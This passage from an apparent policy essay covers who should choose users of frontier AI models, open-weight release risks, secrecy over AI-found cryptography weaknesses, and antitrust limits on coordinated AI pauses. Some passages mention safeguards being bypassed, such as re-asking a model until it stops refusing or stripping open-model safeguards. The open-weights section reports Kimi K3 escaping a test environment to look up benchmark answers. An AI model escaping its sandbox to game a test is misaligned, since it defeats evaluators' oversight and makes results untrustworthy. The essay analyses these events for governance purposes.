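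Figures on blocked requests would also help. If Anthropic let an outsider check a sample, and most of the requests came from academics studying small models, the filter would be doing little for safety, whatever its purpose. Limits on Anthropic's own use of its models for frontier research would be stronger evidence of good faith, because the company would have to give something up.

### Who should choose the users

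A company knows its model best and can cut off a user at once. It can also decide quickly. In July, Anthropic aimed to answer applications for its security programme within two working days. The drawback is that the company has products to sell. According to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026), organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview.

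Amazon, Google and Microsoft, three of the launch partners, also sell access to Anthropic's models. Two other partners, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, sell security products, so smaller security companies had to compete with them without the same tool. All five were reasonable choices because so many people depend on their software. But a small competitor that Anthropic turned away would have no way to know whether the reason was security or business.

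Governments have better information about spies and hostile states, and they don't sell security software. But the US government's intervention in June weakened the case for letting officials choose. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order barring foreigners from Mythos 5 and Fable 5 gave no specific reason. The company understood that officials had seen a way around Fable's safeguards. It replied that the technique had revealed only a few minor, known flaws, and that other public models could find them too.

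Nationality is also a bad test of who will misuse a model. The order shut out Anthropic's own foreign employees and the foreign organisations in Project Glasswing, but would have allowed access to an American criminal. In late June the government let about 100 American organisations use Mythos 5 again, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). That was roughly half the number that had been using Mythos at the start of the month. The rest had to wait while Anthropic negotiated.

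Officials never made clear what standard Anthropic had to meet. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that they had worked with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, Fortune (2026) reports. ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models* adds that Anthropic tightened its safeguards and offered the government more early access. Other developers can learn little from this about how to avoid the same treatment. The government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to Sobhan (2026) in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, so it wasn't singling out Anthropic.

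An independent body could be fairer than either. Anthropic suggested in April that such a body might eventually run large cybersecurity projects, though it didn't propose letting the body choose users. The body could publish its criteria, such as how many people rely on an applicant's software, how well the applicant protects its own systems and whether it has enough staff to fix the flaws it finds. It could also reserve places for researchers, give reasons for refusals and have a separate panel hear appeals. Observatories allocate telescope time in a broadly similar way, with panels of astronomers ranking other astronomers' proposals.

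| Who chooses | Security | Fairness to competitors | Access for independent researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company | Good: it knows the model and can act at once | Poor: it may favour customers and partners | Improving, but it can turn away its critics |
| A government | Mixed: it knows about threats, but may use crude tests such as nationality | Mixed: it has no product to sell, but may have political favourites | Poor for foreigners, and uncertain for others if the criteria are secret |
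| An independent body | Mixed: it would be slower and rely on the company for technical information | Good, if developers and their big customers don't control it | Good, if it reserves places and hears appeals |

The body would have its own problems. Published criteria would show attackers what to fake, and large companies would probably supply many of its experts. It might also take months to set up, and a rival could release a similar model in the meantime.

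Limiting access to selected users protects less as the list grows, whoever chooses them. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that a thief or a rogue employee misuses a given organisation's account. With 50 organisations, that would happen about once in twenty years, and with 200 about once in five. With 200,000, it would happen 200 times a year. Anthropic thinks hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the best security tools. Once the list is that long, filters and quick detection of misuse will matter much more than who is on it.

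This suggests giving the company control at first and later transferring some of it to the independent body. When Anthropic discovers a dangerous ability in a model, it could choose a small first group of users, because nobody else could act as fast. After perhaps 90 days, the independent body would take over new applications and hear appeals from suspended users, though Anthropic could still suspend a suspicious user immediately. The body could also judge whether a rival AI developer's safeguards were good enough to earn full access for frontier research, the decision Anthropic is least able to make impartially.

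## Whether publishing model weights and findings should be restricted

A developer can choose a model's users only until it publishes the weights.

### Why open weights are the hardest case

Most safeguards cost some privacy, research or competition. Open weights serve all three at once, so a limit on publishing them harms all three.

A hospital can run an open model on its own machines without sending patients' records to an AI company. *Unbundling AI Openness* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2026) describes a Boston hospital where Meta's Llama 3.1 did about as well as leading closed models at suggesting diagnoses for complex cases. Scientists need the weights to study a model's inner workings, and a permanent copy lets them repeat an experiment after the developer has retired the model. Any company with servers can also sell access to an open model, which pushes the price down towards the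 cost of computing, as Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* explains. Giving vetted researchers access to a hosted model would preserve some of the benefit to science, but little of the benefit to privacy or competition.

These benefits have limits. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that weights don't reveal what data a model learned from. Publishing them also does little to reduce the concentration of power in chips and cloud computing, the main complaint of those who doubt that "open" AI is really open.

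The features that make open models useful also make them dangerous. Because the developer can't see how the model is used, a hospital can keep its patients' data private, but a criminal can also hide their targets. The developer also can't ban a user, repair a weak safeguard or withdraw the model. Developers can train a model to refuse harmful requests, but anyone with the weights can often train it to stop refusing. Sometimes retraining is unnecessary. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK government's AI Security Institute found that DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open model, occasionally refused hacking tasks, but testers got round this by asking again.

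### The marginal-risk test

Marginal risk is the danger a release adds beyond what people can already do with existing tools. Kapoor, Bommasani and 23 co-authors, some of them from companies that publish open models, proposed six steps for assessing it:

1. Name the threat, including who would attack, how, and with what resources.
2. Work out how large the risk is without open models.
3. Identify the defences people already have, such as spam filters and criminal law.
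4. Look for evidence that open models make things worse than some stated baseline, such as web search or closed models.
5. Consider how easily defenders could deal with the extra risk, perhaps using the same models.
6. State the assumptions and what remains uncertain.

Suppose attackers use open models to break into 100 companies in a year, and 80 of those break-ins would have happened anyway with other tools. The marginal harm from open models is then 20 break-ins. The marginal harm from publishing one more model is even smaller, since it includes only the break-ins that existing open models couldn't have supported.

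When Kapoor and colleagues applied the test to seven earlier studies of misuse, they found gaps in six. They then applied it to two examples of their own. They judged the marginal risk from automatically finding software flaws to be low, because hackers had used such tools for years and defenders could use the new models too. They reached a different conclusion about fake sexual images of real people, because open models let people with no editing skill make them on a laptop or phone and had already caused clear harm. The test can therefore count against releasing a model.

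Publishing a model's weights carries risks beyond deliberate misuse. If a model has a dangerous tendency of its own, its developer can't correct the copies that people have already downloaded. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, escaped a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online.

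The reassuring answer about hacking also depended on Kapoor and colleagues' assumptions that defenders would continue to have better access to the best tools and that better models wouldn't greatly change the balance between attack and defence. Both assumptions look less safe now than in early 2024.

### How far open models trail

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how many days open models lag behind closed ones. He took the best open model's score on a general index of ability and found the first day a publicly available closed model had reached it. AISI made a similar comparison of hacking ability.

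| Ability | Open model | Time behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| General, 3 December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro (China) | 93 days |
| General, 3 December 2026 | Amazon Ergo (US) | 177 days |
| Short hacking tasks, mid-2026 | GLM-5.2 (China) | 4 months |
| Simulated attack on a company network, mid-2026 | GLM-5.2 (China) | Nearly 7 months |

The first two figures depend on the day they are measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and the gap grows daily until someone releases a better open model. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) cites Epoch AI's average of about four months.

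The gap in hacking has narrowed from the 6 to 10 months that AISI measured for most of 2025. But both comparisons may understate how far open models trail the strongest closed ones. Raschka counted only publicly available models, and laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. AISI cautions that its result doesn't predict how soon open models will match the big jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April 2026. A joint British and American assessment, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), tested whether models could turn a known flaw into a working exploit. Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but was well behind the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from helping.

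Keeping weights private therefore seems to delay the spread of an ability by months rather than years. The delay helps if defenders use the time, but it helps much less if they repair software as slowly as they did in the first weeks of Project Glasswing.

### What attackers did in the autumn of 2026

On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks. Attackers were using software, originally designed for security testing, that lets AI agents carry out a break-in. They combined it with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (quoted in Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The resellers offer illicit access to models, so an attacker doesn't necessarily need open weights.

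The threat is real and fairly well described, so the first step of the test is easy. The fourth step is harder because the NCSC's report can't show how many attacks would have happened without open models. It mentions open models and resellers together and gives no figures for how many attackers used each. In July an expert told Axios (*AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier*, 2026) that hackers were still more likely to use Claude and ChatGPT because open models took more skill and computing power, though that may have changed by November.

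Price is one reason to expect a change. AISI estimated that a long hacking run cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could run DeepSeek's model about 71 times for the price of one run with Opus. DeepSeek's model is less capable at hacking, but many cheap attempts may be enough to break into an organisation that still uses an old password.

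Defence looks easier, at least for now. The NCSC said attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen, and that the attacks were noisy enough to detect easily. But one of its senior officials expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, which contradicts one of the assumptions from 2024. In December, the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) warned of a further jump in what frontier models can do. If open models stay four to seven months behind, attackers could have models with similar abilities and no safeguards by the summer of 2027.

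The marginal risk for hacking is therefore probably no longer low, though the evidence doesn't show that a ban on open weights would have prevented many of the autumn's attacks. This evidence is little guide to the risk from biological weapons. Kapoor and colleagues cited two studies which found that language models added little to what people could learn online about making such weapons, but the models they tested are now years out of date.

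### Removing dangerous material before training

A developer can try to make an open model safer by leaving dangerous material out of its training data, so that removing the model's refusals gives a user less access to dangerous knowledge.

In October 2026, Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained without the cuts solved 90.5 per cent of the tasks, while the released version solved 81 per cent. The filter doubled the failure rate, from 9.5 to 19 per cent. But the previous model, K3, had solved only 33.3 per cent, so the filter removed fewer than 10 of the 57 percentage points that the new model could have gained. This is not very surprising, because a model that is good at finding and fixing bugs has most of the skills it needs to exploit them.

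Constantin reports that Moonshot wanted to avoid extending what freely available models could do, which is marginal-risk reasoning. On Moonshot's figures, the filtering achieved this. DeepSeek's open V4.1-Flash scored 85.7 per cent on the same test, so the unfiltered Kimi would have raised the best of these open scores by about 5 points, while the filtered version didn't raise it.

The weakness of this reasoning is that the baseline rises with each new model. If ten developers in turn each publish a model 3 points better than the last, each adds little, but together they add 30 points. A regulator using the test would need to compare new models with those available on a fixed date as well as with the latest release.

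Filtering may work better in biology, where an attacker depends more on specialised knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered text about biological threats out of their models' training data. The models still lacked this knowledge after further training on up to 300 million tokens of such text, and the team detected no loss of unrelated abilities. However, the models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, so filtering offers less protection when a model can search the web.

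### The dispute of July 2026

*Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (Masnick, 2026) reports that the Trump administration considered banning or limiting open-weight models in July 2026. The leading ones were Chinese, and officials worried about national security. They also suspected that Moonshot had built Kimi K3 by distillation, training it on answers from Anthropic's Fable 5. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called this theft and said the United States could impose sanctions. Masnick thinks distillation is a way of learning. He also doubts the accusation, because Fable 5 had been out for only a few weeks and was switched off for part of that time.

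Nvidia organised an open letter in defence of open weights, and most of the AI industry supported it. The letter argued that open weights create competition among developers, cloud companies and chip makers, and keep customers from depending on a single supplier. Nvidia has an obvious interest in open weights, since everyone who runs an open model needs chips. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did not sign at first. After their absence attracted attention, OpenAI and Google signed within days, but Anthropic did not.

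Anthropic, which has never released an open-weight model, said it opposed a ban. In his headline, Masnick accuses it of wanting to "ban everything that makes them good". He also argues that restrictions would backfire because developers around the world would build on Chinese models instead, much as an earlier generation built the internet on Linux.

Anthropic's June proposal for a government veto over dangerous releases helps explain the suspicion. An evaluator applying it could give a closed model credit for its filters, monitoring and account bans, but users can remove almost all of an open model's safeguards. The same rule could therefore block an open model and allow an equally capable closed one. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) argues more broadly that licences and uncertain liability fall hardest on developers who give up control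 of their models. The different treatment can be justified because the risks do differ, but Anthropic would still benefit from it.

By September, according to Mozilla, Washington had "debated a ban and declined it." A ban would have done little about hacking. A rule against publishing weights in the United States could have stopped Amazon from releasing Ergo, but Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is about three months more advanced, would still be available. Forbidding Americans to use Chinese models would affect hospitals and cloud companies, but a criminal could ignore the rule and keep the download. The case for an American restriction would be much stronger if an American company were about to publish a model far more capable than any existing open one.

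### Proposals for a safe harbour

A safe harbour protects people from legal liability if they meet certain conditions. Two recent proposals use safe harbours in nearly opposite ways to settle the argument over open models.

AI laboratories want protection from antitrust law so that they can cooperate on security. In October 2026, the Manhattan Institute suggested granting it on the condition that they publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each model has passed an independent risk evaluation. This would give developers an American alternative to Qwen and DeepSeek whose releases they could plan for.

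A laboratory that would rather sell access to its model than publish the weights has little reason to want the open version to pass evaluation. It could submit a carelessly prepared version and keep its antitrust protection when the evaluator refused the release. Regular retesting would help, because a model that was too dangerous to publish in January might add almost no risk by July if other open models had caught up. In biology, however, the release of one of those other models might itself cause a disaster.

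Atkinson (2025), a former lawyer at the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which publishes open models, would protect much less. In *Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt*, he argues that open developers should obey the same copyright and privacy laws as everyone else. His safe harbour would cover only genuine non-commercial research that meets strict criteria. It would protect a university laboratory but not a start-up selling a product built on open weights, so it would help science more than competition.

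An August 2025 essay in AI Frontiers argues for allowing open models by default and restricting one only when its risk is unacceptable and less burdensome measures would not reduce it enough. The essay understated the danger when it claimed that the best models gave bad actors only negligible advantages. But it accepts that governments could require outside testing before release if necessary.

### Whether weights count as speech

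In the United States, a ban on publishing weights would also face a First Amendment challenge. The best-known precedent is *Bernstein v. United States*. In the early 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. The government classed strong encryption as a munition and told him he needed a licence to export the program, which made it risky to post the code online. He sued in 1995.

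A federal judge ruled that source code, the human-readable form of a program, was speech. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit appeals court agreed, 2–1, because cryptographers use source code to explain ideas to one another. It found the licensing rules unconstitutional because officials had almost unlimited discretion, faced no firm deadline and didn't have to defend a refusal promptly in court. The court then withdrew the decision so that it could rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules before the rehearing, which leaves *Bernstein* influential but not binding.

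Later rulings gave code weaker protection. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000) and *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), two other appeals courts agreed that code is speech but held that the government can regulate what code does. Such a rule must serve a substantial interest unrelated to suppressing ideas and restrict no more speech than necessary. In *Corley*, the court upheld an order that stopped a website from posting a program for unlocking DVDs.

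It is harder to say whether weights are speech. A scientist who publishes weights is sharing a result that others can examine and build on, and the Supreme Court has said that creating and distributing information is speech. But no person wrote the numbers, and nobody can learn an idea by reading billions of them. Weights look more like a compiled, machine-readable program, and the *Bernstein* panel expressly left open whether code in that form is speech.

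Nobel and colleagues argue that people should consider an AI system's data, source code, weights and other components separately, instead of treating AI as simply open or closed. This also helps in deciding what free speech should protect. A paper describing how to train a model has the strongest claim to protection, and readable source code has a good one. Weights have a weaker claim because people mostly use them to make a machine do something.

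Even if weights qualify as protected speech, a court might uphold a narrow restriction. A rule that applied only to models that had failed a test for specific dangers, set a deadline for officials to decide, and gave quick access to a judge would avoid most of the problems in *Bernstein*. A ban on all open models above a compute threshold would be more vulnerable to challenge because it would also cover many harmless models.

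### Findings that could break encryption

Findings can be harder to contain than weights. Kimi K3 has nearly 3 trillion parameters and requires powerful hardware to run, whereas a method for breaking a cipher might fit in a few pages.

In late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic told the US government that their research had found weaknesses in cryptography, which protects bank transfers, private messages and software updates. The companies say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public. Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026) relays a New York Times report that the National Security Agency wanted them to pause the work. A small team coordinating with the agency would do any further research.

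The companies replied on 5 December in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. They had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks, but they announced no pause.

There is a good argument for some secrecy. People can't replace a widely used cipher quickly, and publishing a complete attack before a replacement exists would help spies read encrypted messages, including ones they recorded years earlier.

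In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argues for careful disclosure but against slowing the research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. The gap between open and closed models, which Raschka calculated after the cryptography announcements of 3 December, supports her argument. If models that anyone can download are about three months behind, others may soon find the same weaknesses. They may take longer if the discoveries came from unreleased models well ahead of the public ones, but a pause at two American companies would reduce that lead without slowing anyone else.

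Cryptographers also depend on attacks to learn which algorithms they can trust. In 2005 researchers led by Xiaoyun Wang published a theoretical attack on SHA-1, a method then widely used to check that files and websites were genuine. The first practical attack of the same kind came in 2017, when the main browsers were already abandoning SHA-1 for website certificates. The early warning had given people twelve years to replace it. AI might shorten that interval drastically, which is a reason to publish the warning quickly and hold back the details for longer.

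The new safeguards could do harm if they stop academics from testing ciphers. Academics' requests can look like a criminal's, but their research may produce the replacements for weak ciphers. Verified access would help if it doesn't exclude cryptographers outside the United States, who do much of this research.

The NSA is also an awkward choice to decide when people should learn about a weakness, because it spies on foreign communications as well as protecting American ones, and it kept the EternalBlue flaw secret for spying. If the government went further and ordered the companies not to publish their findings, it would face a heavier burden in court than if it restricted the release of weights, because judges are extremely reluctant to block publication in advance. In 1979 a judge did stop *The Progressive* from printing an article about the design of the hydrogen bomb, but the government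 dropped the case after another publication printed similar information.

A request avoids that problem, though companies may find it hard to refuse a government that switched off Anthropic's models in June. A panel of cryptographers from several countries could advise on timing instead. The companies would tell the panel which systems were affected, warn the public to start replacing them, and publish the full method by an agreed date. They could prove that an attack on an encryption scheme was real, without revealing how it worked, by decrypting messages that the panel had made up.

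## Whether rival companies may agree to slow down

An AI company can delay its own models for as long as it likes, but if two rivals agree to delay theirs, they may be breaking antitrust law, which protects competition by limiting what competitors can agree on. Antitrust law could therefore block a safeguard that companies might otherwise adopt without waiting for a government.

### What the Sherman Act forbids

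Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits every "contract, combination ... or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Taken literally, that would outlaw most business deals, since any contract restrains the people who sign it. Courts therefore judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. But a few kinds of agreement are illegal per se, meaning unlawful whatever reasons the companies give. These include price-fixing and output restrictions, in which competitors agree to make or sell less.

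An agreement to delay AI models looks a lot like an output restriction. If bakeries agree to bake fewer loaves, customers pay more for each loaf. If AI companies agree to release fewer new models, customers may pay the same price, but they go on using old models because no company can win them over with a better one. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) cites *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), in which the Supreme Court said that courts ordinarily condemn limits on output per se because they are so likely to harm competition.

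*NCAA* also recognised an exception. College football teams can't play one another unless they agree on rules, so the Court applied the rule of reason to them, though it still struck down their limits on televised matches. AI companies might argue that they can't offer safe frontier models without common rules, but a judge could reply that they already sell frontier models without them.

Losing such a case is expensive. The Justice Department can bring criminal charges, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), state attorneys general and customers can all sue. Customers who win get three times what they lost. Suppose a company has $65 billion in yearly revenue, and a court finds that a six-month delay made its products worth 10 per cent less than customers paid. Customers would have lost $3.25 billion over those six months, and the company would owe them $9.75 billion. They would find it hard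 to prove how good an unreleased model would have been, but a company's lawyers can't ignore a risk of that size.

### The engineers' safety defence

The most difficult precedent for a safety pause is *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics barred members from discussing fees until a client had chosen an engineer. When the Justice Department sued, the society argued that competitive bidding would lead to cheap, careless work and endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". The Court reasoned that Congress had already decided that competition was good for the public, and that an industry that wanted an exemption had to seek it from Congress.

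Under the ruling, a judge applying the rule of reason can consider whether an agreement improves competition, for example by giving customers enough confidence to buy a product. But the judge isn't supposed to consider the main argument for a pause, which is that the public would be safer with less competition.

Felstead thinks a court might treat AI more leniently than engineering because the risks are catastrophic and fall largely on people who aren't customers. The second reason doesn't distinguish the two, since a bridge that collapses also kills people who never hired the engineer. A better distinction is that the engineers' society banned discussing fees on every project, however safe, while AI companies could agree to pause only models that had failed a test. Even then, they would be asking a judge to accept that competition is sometimes too dangerous.

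### Coordinated pausing

In 2023 Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a scheme called coordinated pausing, which Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, summarises in five steps:

1. Developers have their frontier models tested for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops work on that model and similar ones, and holds back related research.
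3. Other developers hear about the failure and pause their own work on similar models.
4. Researchers study the dangerous capability and put precautions in place.
5. Work resumes once the models meet set safety thresholds.

Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme, and Felstead assesses the legal risk of each. If companies make no promises and pause only under public pressure, the risk is small because they have no agreement. Courts don't find a conspiracy merely because competitors watch one another and independently do the same thing. OpenAI's decision to pause some of its training after the attack on Hugging Face was lawful for this reason. But Anthropic concedes that a company that stops alone mostly changes who is in the lead.

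A formal contract carries the most legal risk. The companies would promise one another to stop research, development and sales whenever a model failed, and a court could treat that as an ordinary agreement to restrict output and refuse to consider their reasons.

In the third version, each company signs a separate contract with the same outside auditor and promises to pause if its own model fails the auditor's tests, or if the auditor reports that a rival's model has failed. Felstead finds this easier to defend, particularly if the auditor is independent and the tests leave no room for discretion. But one company's failed test would still reduce its rivals' output. Separate contracts are also only a partial defence, because courts have sometimes found a conspiracy among competitors who all dealt with the same middleman, each expecting the others to go along.

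In the last version a law requires the pause, and companies that obey it don't violate antitrust law.

The features that make a private pause work also help to prove that the companies made an agreement. Each company needs a firm promise from the others, prompt notice when a model fails, a way to check that everyone has stopped, and some penalty for cheating. Otherwise each has an incentive to keep going while its rivals wait. But someone suing under Section 1 has to prove that an agreement existed and what its terms were, and a well-designed pause would put both in writing. Leaving the terms vague would make the agreement harder to prove, but also easier to break.

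OpenAI's charter shows how close a lawful promise can be to an unlawful one. The company says it will stop competing with a safety-conscious rival, and start assisting it, if that rival comes close to building artificial general intelligence first. Felstead points out that OpenAI could stop competing by itself but could hardly assist a rival without the rival's consent, which would create an agreement between them. He adds that the conditions are too vague for anyone to know when the promise would apply.

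### Amodei's plan and the subscribers' lawsuit

The question became practical on 12 September 2026, when Amodei published his plan for pacing the frontier. He uses "pacing" to mean that companies keep training models but take enough time to align and protect them, with outside evaluators to confirm that they have. He thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because researchers could learn little about controlling dangerous models from the weak ones of the time. Today's models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so he believes even an extra year or two of studying them could greatly reduce the danger.

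Anthropic committed to the plan's first step, the embedded evaluators, which it can take without its rivals' permission. The second step includes limits on how fast AI companies in democratic countries make progress, and Amodei acknowledges that some of this would be legally difficult without the government's support. He asked for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). That would be too narrow for his plan, because it wouldn't necessarily cover a deal that comes out of those conversations.

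Amodei also writes that coordination would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Such coordination would ease the pressure to race, but cartels work the same way, and anyone suing over an actual agreement could use his sentence to support their case.

On the day the essay appeared, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly responded favourably. Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the four companies that make them in a federal court in California, on behalf of paying subscribers across the country. The plaintiffs say that the companies agreed to slow down and that subscribers will get less for their money. They don't object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, says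 AI "could kill us all" if profit-making companies control safety through private agreements.

The complaint relies on the companies' own public statements (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). Those statements look like weak evidence of a conspiracy. Amodei proposed a plan and his competitors praised it, but nobody publicly promised to delay a particular model or accept a particular limit. Amodei's remark about needing a waiver suggests that the companies had not yet made a deal. Altman's reply is more useful to the subscribers, because he said OpenAI saw no need to wait for an antitrust exemption before starting work. But he was talking about giving the public confidence in AI safety, which a company can do without agreeing to slow down.

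Private citizens sued after only six days, which shows that a friendly administration can offer little protection, whatever happens to the case.

### What the Schiff–Banks bill would allow

Two months before Amodei's essay, Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, had introduced the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*. The bill would let companies share information about certain security risks and help one another deal with them. They could also agree to delay or limit the development, testing or release of AI, but only to reduce one of these risks:

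- China, Russia, North Korea or Iran steals, copies or weaponises a model in a way that threatens national security.
- AI gives substantial help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon.
- AI seriously disrupts critical infrastructure.
- People lose much of their ability to oversee, contain or shut down an AI system.
- AI improves itself, or other AI, in a way that makes one of these outcomes substantially more likely.
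- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model for a hostile country, or in a way that could lead to one of the other dangers.

The sponsors mainly present the bill as a response to distillation by Chinese companies. According to a summary from Senator Adam Schiff's office, Anthropic caught Chinese laboratories using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models. That averages only about 670 exchanges per account, so a campaign spread over several American companies could be hard for any one of them to see in full. The companies could find the pattern sooner by comparing suspicious accounts and internet addresses.

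Some AI companies say antitrust law has kept them from discussing some kinds of cooperation. *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, a Just Security article by people who advised the bill's sponsors, quotes testimony from Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for AI safety. He said members had been cautious about discussing how to identify distillation and hadn't discussed how to counter it at all. The article admits that competition and personal rivalries may also keep the companies apart, so an exemption might lead to less cooperation than its supporters expect.

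Before agreeing on a delay, companies would have to send the Justice Department written notice of the specific risk and the limits they planned. If sued, they would have to prove that they acted in good faith and that any other purpose was insubstantial. They would also need internal controls on how they used a competitor's information. The clause on sharing information expressly leaves price-fixing, market division, monopolisation and boycotts illegal, and rules out exchanging price or cost information. It doesn't mention agreed delays, but a price-fixing deal disguised as a delay would fail the purpose test. The Attorney General could also ask a court to stop an arrangement likely to increase the overall danger.

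The table applies the bill's wording to some possible agreements.

| Companies agree to | Would the bill protect them? |
|---|---|
| Share details of accounts that are copying their models | Yes, if they use the information only for security |
| Hold back models that could help make a biological weapon until safeguards are ready | Probably, after notifying the Justice Department |
| Slow down automated AI research that people can no longer oversee | Perhaps, if they can prove a substantial risk of a listed harm |
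| Slow all AI progress so that workers have time to adapt | No, because job losses aren't on the list |
| Keep subscription prices up during a delay | No |

The bill therefore deals with security threats and doesn't authorise a general slowdown. It could still cover an important part of Amodei's plan, because his main worries include AI that improves itself and agents that escape control. But he also lists economic disruption among the risks and wants more time for public debate. A court could decide that an agreement serving all these aims had too many purposes besides security to qualify.

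The bill's main weakness is that outsiders would know very little about a delay. The notice would be exempt from public disclosure, so a customer or a small competitor might not find out that the leading companies had agreed to one. The bill sets no waiting period or end date for a delay, and the Justice Department wouldn't have to approve it. A few months earlier, Felstead (2026) had suggested a tighter approach in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*. He would amend an existing law on joint research to allow limits on output that address a demonstrated risk, through a transparent, time-limited and reviewable process. The Schiff–Banks bill does allow courts to review a delay, but it could also require a public summary and an end date without revealing technical details to attackers.

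Senators also tried to add a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies to the annual defence policy bill, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026).

### The objections to an exemption

Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the FTC, said in September that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for both new regulations and an antitrust exemption. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) reports that he was giving his personal opinion and thought the regulations would keep out new competitors. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said there was "no world" in which he would let the most powerful companies in history collaborate in this way. By October the administration was calling the companies' request "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*).

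Ferguson's suspicion is reasonable, but it applies more to the regulations than to the pause. If only the four leading companies agree to slow down, everyone else gets a chance to catch up. The leaders benefit most when they also persuade the government to restrict newcomers. President Trump said that strong regulation would drive the companies into bankruptcy, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they want regulation in order to protect their profits.

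In 1969 the Justice Department accused the four largest American carmakers of conspiring to delay equipment that would reduce air pollution, partly through a joint research programme. The carmakers settled without admitting wrongdoing. An AI agreement could go wrong in a similar way if companies used safety meetings to promise one another not to spend heavily on a safeguard that customers had started to demand.

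Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse. They want safety talks to go ahead under a suitable structure until Washington provides better leadership. Engineers from rival companies could already exchange test methods and accident reports, for example, with lawyers in the room, published minutes, and no discussion of prices or release dates. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models in 2025 without an exemption. The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, also thinks companies have more room for joint safety work than the argument over an exemption suggests. But such talks can't produce a binding pause, which is what antitrust law makes hardest.

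In November 2026, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* asked a group of prominent antitrust experts whether companies that agree to slow AI for safety need special protection. Most opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance from the Justice Department and the FTC would help. One warned that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another preferred guidance because agencies can correct or withdraw it more easily than Congress can repeal a law. At least one was open to an exemption, and one thought the government should regulate AI directly. The Chamber, a business lobby, chose the experts, so their answers don't show how common each view is in the profession.

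One expert respondent who preferred guidance also thought that *Professional Engineers* arguably prevents agencies and courts from weighing safety against competition. If so, the agencies could promise not to sue over a pause but couldn't make it legal, which weakens the case for guidance.

### Exemption, guidance or a legal duty

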